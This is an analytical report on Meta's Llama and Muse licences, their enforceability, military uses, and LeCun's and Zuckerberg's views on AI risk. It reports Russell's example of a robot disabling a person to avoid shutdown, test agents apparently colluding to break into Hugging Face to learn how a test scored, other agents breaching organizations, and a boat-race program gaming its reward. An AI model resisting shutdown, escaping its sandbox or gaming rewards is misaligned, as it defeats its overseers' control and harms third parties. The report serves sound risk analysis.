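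Under the clause, Meta counted users only once, at the model's release, so a start-up that adopted Llama 2 and later grew to a billion users could keep using it without any review. The licence also set no safety standard for large applicants to meet. Both facts count against a safety purpose, though Meta might conceivably have wanted to review products with 700 million users because a harmful one would reach so many people.

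The user limit did not affect the companies whose models competed most directly with Llama. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and Anthropic's products had far fewer. But Meta restricted these companies through another clause in the Llama 2 licence, which prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and models derived from it. A rival therefore could not have Llama write thousands of practice conversations and train its own model on them. Such bans were ordinary practice in the industry, and OpenAI also barred customers from using its outputs to build competing models. The ban did not improve safety, since anyone could still use the same outputs to train a more dangerous version of Llama.

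Meta dropped this ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. It was promoting the largest 3.1 model as a tool for training smaller ones, and few developers would have wanted it for that purpose if they could not use its outputs. In return, Meta asked for publicity. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs to put "Llama" at the start of its name, and anyone who distributes a product containing Llama to prominently display "Built with Llama". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a mention on the last page of a four-page article would not be prominent enough.

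The change fits better with an attempt to make Llama the standard that other developers build on than with a simple wish to keep competitors weak, because it let competitors learn more from Llama.

Meta also gave people living in the European Union and companies based there no rights to the Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 models that handle images as well as text. This excluded them from both Llama 4 models that Meta released, since both handle images. According to Meta, a company based elsewhere could still sell Europeans a product built on these models, and staff in its European offices could build it.

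These exceptions make a safety motive unlikely, since they let the same models reach the same European public. Meta had said in July 2024 that it would withhold such models from the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. The exclusion probably reduced Meta's legal exposure, as did a clause that ends the licence of anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe their rights. Under that clause, a publisher that used Llama in its offices would have to stop using it before bringing a copyright case like *Kadrey v. Meta*.

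### The dispute over "open source"

Two days after Meta released Llama 2, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, objected to Meta's use of the term. Points 5 and 6 of that definition bar licences from discriminating against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the OSI welcomed the wider access to AI but wrote that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

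The user limit conflicts with point 5 of the definition because it treats the largest companies differently, and the list of forbidden uses conflicts with point 6. A licence whose only restriction was a ban on building weapons would also fail the definition, so failing it is weak evidence of a commercial motive.

The argument widened in October 2024, when OSI published a separate definition for AI. According to *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It* (Jasser, 2026), the definition requires a developer to disclose the complete training code and enough about the training data for others to recreate the system. The paper goes further and calls for the training data to be public. Very few models meet this stricter standard, among them OLMo from the non-profit Allen Institute.

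Meta told reporters that it disagreed with the Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) new definition of open source, and that older definitions did not capture the complexity of AI models. This is a reasonable point about training data, which has no exact counterpart in ordinary software, but it does not answer objections to the licence. OSI replied in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that Llama 3 failed even the old software definition, so there was no need to bring up the new one. It urged readers to press Zuckerberg and LeCun to change the terms.

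Meta's account of the licence is more careful than its advertising. Meta does not give a yes or no answer when asked whether Llama is open source. It calls the terms a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protections against misuse, and says it wants to encourage both research and business while releasing AI responsibly. This explains the list of forbidden uses, but not the 700 million limit or the old ban on training with outputs.

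The "open source" label also has legal value. The EU's AI Act exempts open source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* notes. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, models do not qualify for this exemption if their licences restrict use based on the number of users, as Llama's did.

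### The licences of 2026

Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, which OSI has approved. Anyone may use, change and sell the model, provided they keep the legal notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence has no limit on users and no list of forbidden uses. A competitor the size of ByteDance can build on Glimmer without asking. (The licence alone would not satisfy OSI's definition for AI, which also covers training code and data.)

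With Glimmer, Meta dropped its restrictions on both misuse and competitors. According to Mynavi News, Glimmer can plan a task, use other software, check the results and recover from failures. It is almost certainly more capable than Llama 2, so Meta cannot have dropped the restrictions because Glimmer was weaker than the Llama models that carried them. Meta may have judged that Glimmer added little danger in 2026, when many comparable models were already free. It may also have concluded that the old restrictions had not prevented much harm.

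For Muse Spark Open, the larger model it released in October, Meta went back to a licence of its own. Meta says only that the Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers use the model for free. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a business must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before selling API access to the model if it and its affiliates had more than $20 million in gross revenue over the past twelve months. The article also reports that developers may distil smaller models from it.

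Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had used the same $20 million threshold in July for its Kimi K3 model. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi’s Tightrope*, called that figure "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models earns more. They expected Moonshot to get a share of the revenue from the resulting agreements, while companies that ran Kimi K3 for their own use would pay nothing. Moonshot's definition of a model-hosting business excludes products that only contain the model as a feature, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

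This threshold is low enough that nearly every company hosting Muse Spark Open must negotiate with Meta. Llama's user limit affected only a few very large companies, and small hosts such as Together AI could rent out Llama without Meta's permission. That suited Meta in 2023 and 2024, when it sold no access itself and wanted Llama to spread. By October 2026 Meta had its own API, so every host of Muse Spark Open competed with it for customers. No new danger explains why Meta would restrict companies that resell the model but not those that run it privately.

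The clause puts Meta at a disadvantage to DeepSeek. Financial Express points out that DeepSeek's permissive licences let cloud companies host its models without a revenue limit. A host that dislikes Meta's terms can therefore offer DeepSeek's models instead. Meta accepted this to keep some control over sales. It did not try to stop other developers from training on its model's outputs, probably because it had already put the stronger Muse Wonder on sale.

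*The main restrictions in Meta's licences*

| Restriction | Models | Whom it mainly affects | How easily Meta can detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | The largest technology companies | Easily, if the product is public |
| No training of other language models on outputs | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Rival developers | With difficulty |
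| "Llama" in the names of models trained with it | Llama 3 to Llama 4 | Developers who publish such models | Easily, if they admit using Llama |
| No rights for EU-based developers | Image-reading models from Llama 3.2 on | European companies and hobbyists | Easily for public products |
| Separate agreement for hosts above $20 million in revenue | Muse Spark Open | Companies that sell access | Easily |
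| List of forbidden uses | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | Anyone planning a banned use | Rarely |

### Why bans on misuse are hard to enforce

Each Llama licence incorporates a separate acceptable use policy that lists forbidden uses. These include violence, weapons, military work and espionage. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also bans spam, fake reviews and passing off the model's outputs as human work, and it requires developers to tell their users about known dangers.

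Meta can enforce these prohibitions only if it discovers a breach. It confirms that it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model returns, unless someone sends that text to Meta or publishes it. The privacy that attracts businesses to open weights also hides criminal use from Meta.

If Meta learns of a breach, it can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. If the user refuses, Meta would have to sue, and the Llama licence gives California courts exclusive jurisdiction. It is also unsettled whether US copyright protects weights, since an automated process produces them. If copyright does not protect them, Meta would have to rely on contract law, which is harder to use against someone who got a copy elsewhere and never accepted the terms.

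The commercial clauses are much easier to enforce. A cloud company has to advertise the models it rents out, and it has lawyers, money and a reputation to protect. But Meta does not always act on an obvious breach. DeepSeek named one of its Llama-based reasoning models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, although the licence required the name to begin with "Llama", and Meta brought no publicly known case over it.

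The acceptable use policy has some effect on people who intend to obey it. Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help run the grid in Burlington. The policy forbids this because the grid is critical infrastructure. A responsible company would choose another tool, which might prevent an accident, but someone planning to attack the grid would ignore the policy.

So the policy could reduce accidents and help Meta disown abuses, but it was a poor defence against people who set out to cause a catastrophe. Meta's lawyers must have known this. A company that seriously feared such misuse of Llama would have needed stronger protection than the licence before publishing the weights. Releasing them under this licence is consistent with leaders who thought the danger was small, or who gave it little thought because release was good for business.

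### Chinese and American military users

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military tool, ChatBIT, on Llama. Their paper, published that June, had six authors from three institutions, two of which were under the army's Academy of Military Science. They further trained a Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could help gather intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions. They claimed that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they defined performance. Reuters could not establish whether the army had used it.

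Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorized and broke its acceptable use policy. It also said that a single, outdated American model mattered little when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that so little training data could have achieved much.

She may well have been right about ChatBIT, which is poor evidence that Llama gave the Chinese army an important new capability. But the licence clearly didn't stop the researchers. Meta apparently did nothing to stop them either, and their work became known because they published it. If they used the 13-billion-weight version of the original LLaMA, which had leaked, they may never have accepted any terms from Meta.

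Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. The acceptable use policy had barred military work for Americans too, so Meta granted an exception, which it later extended to several allied countries. On the day of the announcement, Scale AI, in which Meta would buy its 49 percent stake seven months later, introduced Defense Llama, a version for planning military and intelligence operations. Meta is unlikely to have arranged all this over a weekend, so the Chinese case probably affected the timing of the announcement at most.

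Until then, the ban had kept law-abiding American contractors from using Llama for military work, while Chinese military researchers used it anyway. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the new policy by arguing that America and its allies would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world standard. This national security argument also served Meta's commercial interest in making Llama the standard. Meta still invites government agencies and their partners to request permission for uses that the Llama policy forbids, and decides case by case.

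The Chinese report did not lead Meta to restrict its next models. Meta published Llama 4 five months later, and Glimmer's Apache licence dropped the military ban, so the Chinese army could build a tool on Glimmer without breaking Meta's terms. According to TechCentral.ie, Wang said in October 2026 that he expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open as well, and he regarded foreign adoption as a good outcome.

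## Yann LeCun's arguments against catastrophic risk and his influence at Meta

Meta's licences could not stop a determined attacker, but that would matter little if the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. Yann LeCun argued this more publicly than anyone else at Meta. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. LeCun was already dismissing that fear in 2019, before Llama existed, so he did not invent his view to justify the releases.

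### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the basic argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 essay in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence helps a system reach goals but does not supply them. Animals evolved a survival instinct, but AI systems did not evolve and will have the goals that people give them. People expect a clever machine to seek power, they wrote, because intelligence helped our primate ancestors to dominate one another. LeCun and Zador worried more about AI weapons and lost jobs than about machines seeking power.

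LeCun still held this view in June 2023, when he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell publicly debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto, who thought that AI research poses an existential threat (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). In an interview with The Hub (2023) before the debate, LeCun pointed out that orangutans are intelligent and have no desire to dominate anybody.

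Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had answered the 2019 essay in a discussion on Facebook. He argued that a machine could resist shutdown without any survival instinct, and gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, but it has a button that disables that person.

Suppose that fetching the coffee earns 1 point and that the chance of a shutdown is 2 percent. The robot's expected score is 0.98 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so a robot that maximizes its score presses the button. The same holds for any chance of shutdown above zero. This is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, in which almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running and gain power, because both help it achieve that goal.

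LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would build such a robot without safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. In the example, a penalty of more than 0.02 points for disabling a person would be enough. If a safeguard failed, engineers could change the robot's objective or build a second machine to stop it.

But a penalty only prevents harms that somebody thought to include. Russell's example of a badly chosen goal was Facebook, which once selected posts to maximize clicks. LeCun drew the opposite lesson, because Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the goal. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9 percent chance of solving such problems, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity. In written testimony to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell asked how people could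 keep power "forever" over machines more powerful than themselves.

Events in 2026 supported part of Russell's argument. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test awarded points. Nobody had given them a wish to dominate, but they attacked another company because it helped with the goal they already had.

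Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured security tests. In both cases the companies were running hacking exercises, so the agents were already looking for targets. Neither case shows an AI system trying to take lasting control from people, which is what Russell fears most.

LeCun had rejected an earlier warning about AI hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. When US senator Chris Murphy called for regulation, LeCun told him that people were using dubious studies to frighten the public and get open models banned. The Hugging Face attack is hard to explain this way, because Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

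### Why LeCun thought language models were too weak

LeCun's second reason for calm was that he thought language models were far from human intelligence. He recalled in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that he had argued for years for the method behind them, self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by filling in missing parts of its data. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), his written statement to the Senate Intelligence Committee, he admitted that the results had surprised him but warned against mistaking fluency for intelligence. He wrote that a child can easily learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, but no robot could yet do the same.

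LeCun thought two abilities were missing. One was a world model, which lets a system predict what will happen next and how its own actions would change that. The other was planning, which means comparing possible sequences of actions before choosing one. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records him telling senators that a language model can only retrieve plans from its training and adapt them.

In talks that year, LeCun also gave a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail at long tasks. They are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token at a time. Suppose each token has the same independent chance, e, of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then

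(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 1 percent, an answer of 500 tokens is right less than 1 percent of the time. The formula is correct, but its assumptions are doubtful because errors are not independent and newer models often correct their own mistakes. In June 2023 LeCun bet that autoregressive models would disappear within five years. They were still the basis of the leading chatbots in late 2026, though his bet runs until mid-2028.

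In the same interview with The Hub, LeCun called these models "intrinsically unsafe". He meant that they would be dangerous if making them larger led to human-level intelligence, which he did not expect. His case for releasing Llama's weights therefore depended heavily on that technical forecast. If it was wrong, Meta was helping to spread a design that its own chief AI scientist considered unsafe.

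The Hugging Face attack is a reason not to rely on that forecast. LeCun might deny that the agents were really planning, but they worked together on a long and complicated task. They did not need to understand physical objects such as dishwashers, because software can do serious damage through computer networks alone.

People can also misuse a model that has no dangerous goals. LeCun answered that good people outnumber bad ones, have more money and will have better AI. He told the senators that social networks already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda. This defense works when defenders can respond as quickly as attackers act. It is less reassuring against an engineered disease, because one successful attack could kill many people before anyone could respond. Bengio had raised this problem in 2019, when he asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous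 AI.

### Guardrails and the comparison with aircraft

LeCun hoped to replace language models with what he calls objective-driven AI. He described the basic design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The system first estimates the current state of the world. It then considers several series of actions and uses its world model to predict where each would lead. It gives every predicted outcome a cost:

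total cost = cost of failing at the task + cost of violating the guardrails.

Finally, the system carries out the actions with the lowest total cost. A kitchen robot might find that the fastest way to slice bread would bring the knife close to a child. A large guardrail cost would make it choose a slower way. LeCun's system would check every plan against its guardrails before acting, whereas a language model learns during training to refuse certain requests, and a clever prompt can sometimes get around this.

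LeCun told The Hub that he had not yet built this system and did not know whether it would work, but that he was not worried because he had a solution. The design also has the same weakness as his answer to the coffee robot, because the guardrails have to cover every serious harm and the world model has to predict each one. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, gave the Senate committee an example of a badly chosen objective. OpenAI had trained a program to race a boat, but the program learned to collect more points by crashing.

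In 2019 LeCun argued that machines would be easier to control than people because engineers can change a machine's objectives directly. But if a company publishes the whole system, including its weights, anyone else can change those objectives too, and can remove the penalty for violating a guardrail.

LeCun's favourite comparison was with aircraft. He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone has invented it is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in isolation and improve them step by step. He said they would not build such systems if they could not make them safe, and gave the example of nuclear-powered cars, a 1950s idea that people abandoned as too dangerous.

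Tegmark was less confident that companies would stop. He told The Hub that commercial pressure had already led them to connect AI to the internet and teach it to write code, despite warnings from cautious researchers. The 2026 break-ins also showed that isolation can fail. But OpenAI's response partly supports LeCun, since the company moved to contain the agents and later paused some of its training for two weeks to improve safeguards.

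OpenAI could respond like this because its models ran on computers it controlled. Aircraft became safe partly because authorities can ground every plane of a faulty type, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in this way. LeCun told the senators that outsiders were constantly sending Meta feedback that made its models safer. Meta could use this feedback to improve the next version, but not the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. LeCun's comparison therefore supports gradual development much better than it supports publishing weights.

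### The danger of a few companies controlling AI

LeCun did fear one large danger from AI, that a few companies would control it. At the Senate hearing he predicted that people would eventually use AI assistants for everything they do online. These assistants would hold all human knowledge, and he thought it "too dangerous" for a single company to own them. He wanted people around the world to contribute to them, as they do to Wikipedia, so that the assistants would know every language and culture.

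Later in 2023, LeCun replied to Tegmark in a post reproduced in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*. He accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would protect their own companies. He wrote that if Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio succeeded in frightening the public, a small number of companies would control AI, which he called the real catastrophe.

This argument for openness does not depend on the risk being low. Someone who thought AI could kill millions of people might still publish a model to prevent a dictatorship or monopoly that seemed even worse. LeCun's argument that language models are weak, by contrast, justifies publishing a model only as long as that model is weak.

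The two arguments therefore have opposite implications as AI improves. If Meta released Llama because the model was too weak to be dangerous, it should become more cautious with stronger models. If it released Llama to prevent a few companies from controlling AI, it should be most eager to release its strongest model, which would give its owner the most power. Zuckerberg has also argued for openness as a way to balance power.

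Not everyone who fears concentrated power supports open weights. Bengio wrote in 2019 that no person, company or AI system should have too much power, yet he opposes the open release of very capable models. Ding suggested to the senators that developers could offer powerful models through an API, which would let researchers study them and let the developer set rules. The developer would still be in charge, which is what LeCun objects to. But open weights would not end the concentration of power either, because only a few companies can afford the computers to train the best models or run them for billions of people.

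LeCun qualified both arguments. He told the committee that not every model can or should be open and that the law should not require openness. He wanted the basic technology to stay open, with companies free to build their own closed products on it.

### Who decided to release Llama 2

LeCun wanted Meta to share its research long before anyone there was debating the risks of chatbots. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that when Zuckerberg recruited him in 2013, LeCun first asked whether Facebook would open-source its work. He told Zuckerberg that nobody has a monopoly on good ideas. LeCun was told that Facebook already shared its software, so the company was partly open before he joined. As chief AI scientist, he advised Meta on AI strategy, so he could argue for a release but not order one.

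Meta released the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, a restriction LeCun attributed to fear of criticism much more than to danger. In November 2022, FAIR had released Galactica, a language model for science, but shut down its public demonstration after three days because the model invented sources and gave absurd answers. When someone asked LeCun why LLaMA was less open, he said that people had attacked Meta viciously the last time it made a language model available to everyone.

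After LLaMA leaked, developers wrote to Zuckerberg, LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, asking for a fully open version. Meta's leaders discussed the question in weekly calls. Goldman writes that LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who then led FAIR, wanted a wide release because it would improve the model faster and at lower cost. A wide release could also help Meta catch up with its rivals. Other executives worried that Meta would never be able to charge for something it had given away, and that it might face legal trouble if someone used the model for hacking.

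Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, said that Zuckerberg spoke to people on every side. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg then made the decision himself and said, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Zuckerberg may have been close to a decision for some time. Before the launch, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Meta was mainly discussing how to release the model, according to The Decoder.

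In a similar account of the first LLaMA, GZERO Media reports that LeCun proposed openness and Meta's lawyers warned that regulators might object to a powerful model that criminals and foreign adversaries could use. It says Zuckerberg sided with LeCun because he wanted to attract talent and investors. GZERO may have conflated the two decisions, since Meta restricted access to the first LLaMA, but it describes the same roles for LeCun, the lawyers and Zuckerberg.

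These accounts only modestly support the view that Meta released the weights because its leaders thought the risk was low. The executives discussed misuse, and Zuckerberg released the model anyway, so he cannot have thought the danger was very great. But the reasons Goldman reports for the release are speed, cost and competition. Even LeCun, who had a well-developed theory of why AI would not take over, seems to have argued mainly that openness would help Meta. The evidence is limited because LeCun and Al-Dahle were speaking in 2024, when the release looked like a great success, and the executives who opposed it remain unnamed.

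LeCun's influence on Llama shrank after Llama 2. Zuckerberg had formed Al-Dahle's product group soon after the first LLaMA, and it built the later models. In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR into the same part of the company, and LeCun, Pineau and Al-Dahle all reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. LeCun wrote in 2025 that he had done no technical work on the later Llamas, although he had pushed Meta to open Llama 2. He continued to defend openness in public, but no known account shows that he decided any release after Llama 2.

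### LeCun's departure

By the summer of 2025, LeCun and Zuckerberg wanted different things. Zuckerberg was disappointed with Llama 4 and had put Alexandr Wang in charge of a new laboratory to pursue superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. LeCun thought AI was still far from matching even a cat's intelligence, according to Digital Watch's *Meta pursues two AI paths with internal tension*.

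Meta's commitment to openness was also in doubt. Quartz noted that Zuckerberg did not mention open source in his memo announcing the new laboratory. It also cited a New York Times report that Meta executives had discussed investing less in Llama and perhaps using closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The technology writer M.G. Siegler observed that LeCun was still resharing posts about open source AI. Siegler also quoted LeCun's prediction that the winning platform would be the open one, which is a claim about business rather than safety.

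LeCun's own position was weakening. Meta named Shengjia Zhao, a researcher from OpenAI, chief scientist of the new laboratory. It also began to review FAIR's work more strictly before publication, which some employees felt limited their scientific freedom. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that LeCun had considered resigning in September, partly because of Zhao's appointment.

In November 2025 LeCun announced that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to start a company. The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is based in Paris and builds AI around world models. It announced about $1 billion in funding in March 2026. LeCun now has a financial interest in his claim that language models are a dead end, though he was making that claim years before he founded the company.

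Since leaving, he has criticized Meta mostly for its research. According to Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*, he said that he started at Meta with complete freedom and plenty of money. He said Meta later fell behind because, although his colleagues had many new ideas, the teams building Llama chose methods that were "essentially safe and proved", meaning technically cautious. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Wang learned quickly but had no research experience. None of these complaints suggests that Meta had become more afraid of AI.

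LeCun's exit does not clearly show whether leaders' beliefs about risk explain Meta's decisions on releasing weights. About three months after Meta's best-known sceptic about catastrophic risk left, the company launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. But Meta also had a new head of AI, a previous model that had disappointed and a new plan to compete with the leading laboratories. Any of these could have led it to close its models, whatever LeCun thought.

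The order of events is a further problem. LeCun's departure cannot have started the discussion of closed models, because executives were already having it in mid-2025, months before he resigned. He may even have left because of the same change of direction. Zuckerberg, who had made the decision on Llama 2, was in charge throughout. In August 2026, after LeCun had left, Meta released Muse Glimmer on freer terms than any Llama model.

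## Mark Zuckerberg's stated views on AI risk

LeCun could only advise Meta on its releases, so whether leaders' views of risk explain those releases depends mainly on what Zuckerberg thought of the danger from AI. He has discussed it publicly since 2017. His view then can fairly be described as dismissive, but only some of his statements since have been.

### The 2017 dispute with Elon Musk

In July 2017, Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was the greatest risk civilization faced. About a week later, Zuckerberg said in a live video Q&A that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called them "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited (Vanian, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*).

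Zuckerberg reasoned that anyone who argues against AI also argues against safer cars and better diagnosis of the sick, according to Ladders, a careers site. His argument is that AI is useful, but a useful technology can still be dangerous. Musk wanted governments to regulate AI but had not proposed giving it up, and Tesla was trying to build self-driving cars.

A commercial interest in AI cannot fully explain Zuckerberg's optimism. Vanian noted that Zuckerberg's and Musk's businesses both already depended on AI, yet Musk had come to the opposite view. Facebook also had no large language model to sell or give away in 2017, so Zuckerberg's low opinion of doomsday warnings did not begin as a justification for Llama, though it must have made Llama easier to justify later.

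### Two conditions for release

Zuckerberg gave a more careful answer in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in April 2024, on the day Meta released Llama 3. Zuckerberg thought AI was unlikely to go from somewhat intelligent to extremely intelligent overnight, as some people feared, because the supply of chips and energy limits how fast it can improve. Like LeCun, he thought intelligence could exist without aims of its own, which would make AI a very valuable tool.

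Zuckerberg said he had not committed Meta to releasing everything. He said Meta would not release a model if it could do something qualitatively new and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what ability would change his mind, Zuckerberg did not name one. He said the question was which harmful behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate once it had seen them.

Patel pointed out that anyone with a model's weights can train away its safeguards. He imagined a model that could look at a failed smallpox culture and explain what to change. Zuckerberg agreed that this was a problem, but said he lay awake worrying more about an untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger AI than everyone else. That may be the greater danger, but raising it doesn't address the misuse Patel described.

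Taken literally, Zuckerberg's test would have kept Meta from publishing any model with a seriously harmful ability, since the company cannot mitigate anything in copies that other people control. He was publishing Llama 3 because he thought it had no such ability. He expected fraud and incitement to violence to be the main harms from current models and the next generation, and perhaps the one after that. He left open what he would do about stronger models. When Patel said he wished Meta would write down in advance which abilities would stop a release, Zuckerberg called it a fair point.

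Patel also asked Zuckerberg whether Meta would release a model that had cost $10 billion, assuming it was totally safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg replied. He added that if the model itself became the product, opening it would be a trickier economic decision because Meta would be commoditizing itself. He did not think Meta was in that position yet.

Patel's question is especially useful for separating risk from business strategy because it assumed the model was not dangerous. Zuckerberg still made release depend on whether it helped Meta. By his own account, then, a model had to be low-risk to be released, but the reason to release it was the benefit to Meta.

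He was also confident that openness would last. He said many investors assumed it was only a pause before Meta made its models proprietary, and he compared this to the ancient view of peace as the time before the next attack. Two years later, Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights.

### Intentional and unintentional harm

In a July 2024 open letter that also gave his business reasons for releasing Llama, Zuckerberg divided AI's potential harms into two kinds. Unintentional harm is harm that nobody running the system wants, and his examples ranged from bad health advice to a model that copies itself or pursues a goal at humanity's expense. Intentional harm occurs when somebody uses a model to hurt people.

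Zuckerberg argued that open models were safer against unintentional harm because more people could examine them, and TIME noted that he cited the security record of open source software. For intentional harm, he expected governments and large companies to restrain smaller bad actors because they have more computing power. He also doubted that keeping models closed would stop hostile states from getting them, since their spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive.

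The comparison with software is only partly convincing. A programmer reading source code can find the faulty line and correct it, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Outsiders with the weights can still run experiments that an API does not allow, such as measuring what happens inside the model when it gives a false answer. Releasing weights therefore helps researchers find faults more than it helps anyone fix them.

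In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg called most of the truly catastrophic AI scenarios science fiction, but he did not dismiss the risks entirely. He named some of the worst scenarios and gave reasons why openness would help. In his July 2025 letter on superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier enthusiasm for openness.

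### The balance-of-power argument

Zuckerberg set out his views most fully in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, the day Meta released Muse Glimmer. He wrote that the ultimate question was how humanity would keep control over AI, and accepted that losing control could put humanity in peril. He believed his rivals hoped to prevent this by taking enough time to perfect a single benevolent superintelligence, which he thought could not exist. *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (Knapp, 2026) reports that he had told the New York Times the same in July.

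His argument can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's values conflict, so no single superintelligence can serve everyone.
2. If many people and businesses have superintelligent agents with different goals, the agents will check one another.
3. Police, armies and other defenders will have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models.
4. Therefore the safest course is to distribute superintelligence widely, so that no person, company, government or AI system has far more of it than the rest.

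Zuckerberg illustrated this with the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win in court even when wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today, when the richer side can often hire better lawyers.

Zuckerberg is right that people's values conflict, but this does not fully support his argument. He gave the example of a rival's model that had refused, on ethical grounds, to help write a letter about school testing, which people do disagree about. But almost everyone agrees that an AI should not help start an epidemic or resist being switched off. A developer can try to make a model safe in those respects without settling every moral dispute, and Zuckerberg himself allowed for "important legal and safety boundaries".

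The lawyers in his example check each other because a court supervises them and enforces the result. Competing agents would not always have a judge. They would also need different goals and faults, and a billion agents running on the same model may all fail in the same way. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face instead of stopping it. This shows that a large number of agents is not enough, though it does not show how agents serving different people would behave, because these agents were working on the same test. Zuckerberg partly anticipated this problem, writing that several leading laboratories with different values would strengthen the balance.

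Zuckerberg also argued that people will not trust agents that act against them, so developers will have solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want, by the time billions of people use agents. But everyday use only tests agents on everyday tasks. Someone may reasonably trust an agent to book a flight without knowing what it would do if it could resist correction.

### When attack is cheaper than defence

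More computing power does not always protect the defender. An attacker needs one way in, whereas a defender has to close them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's software has 1,000 flaws and its AI repairs 99 percent of them, leaving ten. A much weaker attacker has only a 20 percent chance of finding any particular flaw. If the chances are independent, the probability that he finds at least one is

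1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent.

If the defender repairs 99.9 percent of the flaws, one remains and the attacker's chance falls to 20 percent. The defender's advantage matters most when the repairs are nearly complete. Zuckerberg expects AI to reach that point eventually by making most of the world's code verifiably secure, and he may be right. His argument is weaker for the years before then, especially for a hospital or small town that is slow to install repairs. He recognized this problem and proposed that labs help the government protect critical systems early.

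To support his view, Zuckerberg pointed out in the essay that companies dealing with recent security incidents, such as the one at Hugging Face, had used widely available open models to fix weaknesses. A defender with its own copy of a model does not have to convince a provider that its questions about hacking are innocent.

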